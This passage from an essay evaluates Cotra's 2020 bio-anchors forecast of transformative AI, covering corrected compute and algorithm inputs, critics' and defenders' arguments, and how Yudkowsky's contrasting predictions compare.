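If transformative AI arrived in 2032, Cotra's 2020 forecast would look poor as a best guess, because it gave a 15% chance of arrival by 2036. That wouldn't prove her wrong, since events with a 15% chance do happen. But someone who had given 45% would deserve three times as much credit, and Cotra's own revised figure of 35% in 2022 would deserve more than twice as much.

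An arrival in 2032 would be consistent with the upper-bound reading, but so would any other early arrival, because on that reading the probability of arrival by 2036 is simply at least the model's 18%. It would also be consistent with an upper bound of 2100, or with a bound of 2052 chosen at random. It would fit Yudkowsky's view at least as well as it fits the upper-bound reading.

An early arrival would be more informative if we knew how developers achieved it. If transformative AI is developed from today's large trained networks, that would support the premise, which Yudkowsky doubted, that training such networks can work. It would not show that the 300-trillion-parameter network in Cotra's calculation was the right size. If transformative AI comes from a method unlike deep learning, we won't learn whether training large networks would have worked.

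The upper-bound reading faces a harder test with the corrected inputs, which put the affordability date around 2032. It now implies at least roughly even odds of transformative AI by then. If effective compute passes 10³⁵ FLOP in 2020 terms and the decade ends without transformative AI, the likely explanation is either that the compute requirement is in the upper half of Cotra's distribution or that something other than computation is holding developers back.

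Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. An arrival that year would be twelve years before the published median, ten years from Cotra's best guess and eight years after the corrected affordability date. Defenders of the upper bound could therefore cite the original forecast, while critics could cite the corrected one.

### Who forecast better

Alexander thinks Cotra got the hard parts right. He argues that progress has come from computation and can be measured in effective FLOP, and that correcting two growth rates, or even just the one for algorithms, would have produced a forecast that still looked good six years later. He thinks the odd anchors did little harm because the highest and lowest cancel out. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, keeping only a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the dates.

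A critic who replied to the retrospective in 2026 thought this far too kind. Estimates built from several guesses can work well when each guess is close. For example, five independent errors of a factor of two tend to combine into an error of less than a factor of five. But if the forecaster has no idea what one of the quantities is, the answer is worthless, however careful the other steps are. Averaging several anchors helps only if the method that produces them is sound.

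The critic's example was the evolution anchor, most of which is computation in the nervous systems of tiny worms. The critic saw no reason why worms should matter to how human intelligence evolved, and took the inclusion of such a number as a reason to distrust all the others. In the critic's view, a forecast that gives weight to baseless assumptions isn't reliable just because their effects roughly cancel. The critic concluded that Cotra's method failed, her forecast was bad and Yudkowsky's was much better.

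The critic also disputed Alexander's account of why progress had been fast. By the critic's estimate, GPT-5 took less than ten times the training computation of GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had taken about a hundred times more than the one before. Progress sped up anyway, because models had begun to reason at length before answering. According to Epoch AI, the best score on its index of AI abilities grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reports strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributes it to reasoning models.

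If so, training computation alone has become a worse guide to ability than Cotra assumed, and Anthropic's disclosure also suggests this. One defender of Cotra replied that long reasoning is worth about two years of progress and soon costs more than hiring a person, and thought it changes the longer trend very little.

Another commenter doubted that the inputs had produced the date. If Cotra had used a faster rate of algorithmic progress, the commenter suggested, she might have adjusted something else until the result sounded reasonable again. Alexander replied that she'd had little freedom, since she knew of only one suitable study, and even rounding its rate up would have left her date much too late. The commenter objected that Cotra's 2022 update had moved her median ten years earlier through several changes, none of which was simply a faster rate of algorithmic progress, so she must have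 had other ways to reach an earlier date.

Crox's calculation also counts against the idea that only one parameter was wrong. Faster growth alone moved the forecast from Davidson's model only to late 2034. The rest of the shift came from making the required computation 5,000 times smaller, and that requirement is what the anchors are meant to estimate. Alexander also cites the corrected model's agreement with what people now expect, but this evidence is weak too. People expect AGI around 2030 partly because they have seen the same rapid growth that Crox entered into the model.

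Some earlier critics identified the weakness without rejecting the method. Marius Hobbhahn warned in 2022 that the model was probably overconfident because Cotra had entered single values, not ranges, for the pace of hardware and algorithms. The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that the whole calculation depended on Moore's law continuing, and added in passing that the forecast for algorithms deserved even less trust. Alexander thinks Nostalgebraist was wrong about Moore's law but right that a complicated model can depend on one or two casual guesses. If Cotra had entered a wide range for algorithmic progress, her model would have put the probability of affordability by 2031 above the 10% it gave, even with the same median.

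Yudkowsky's record is harder to judge, because he gave no probabilities by year. He was right that Cotra's dates were too late and, so far, wrong that deep learning would stall. In December 2022, just after ChatGPT came out, he guessed that scaling it up would not produce AGI and that AGI would take "surprisingly long from here". In the same post he wrote that a child conceived that month might have a fair chance of living to see kindergarten, which would be in about 2028.
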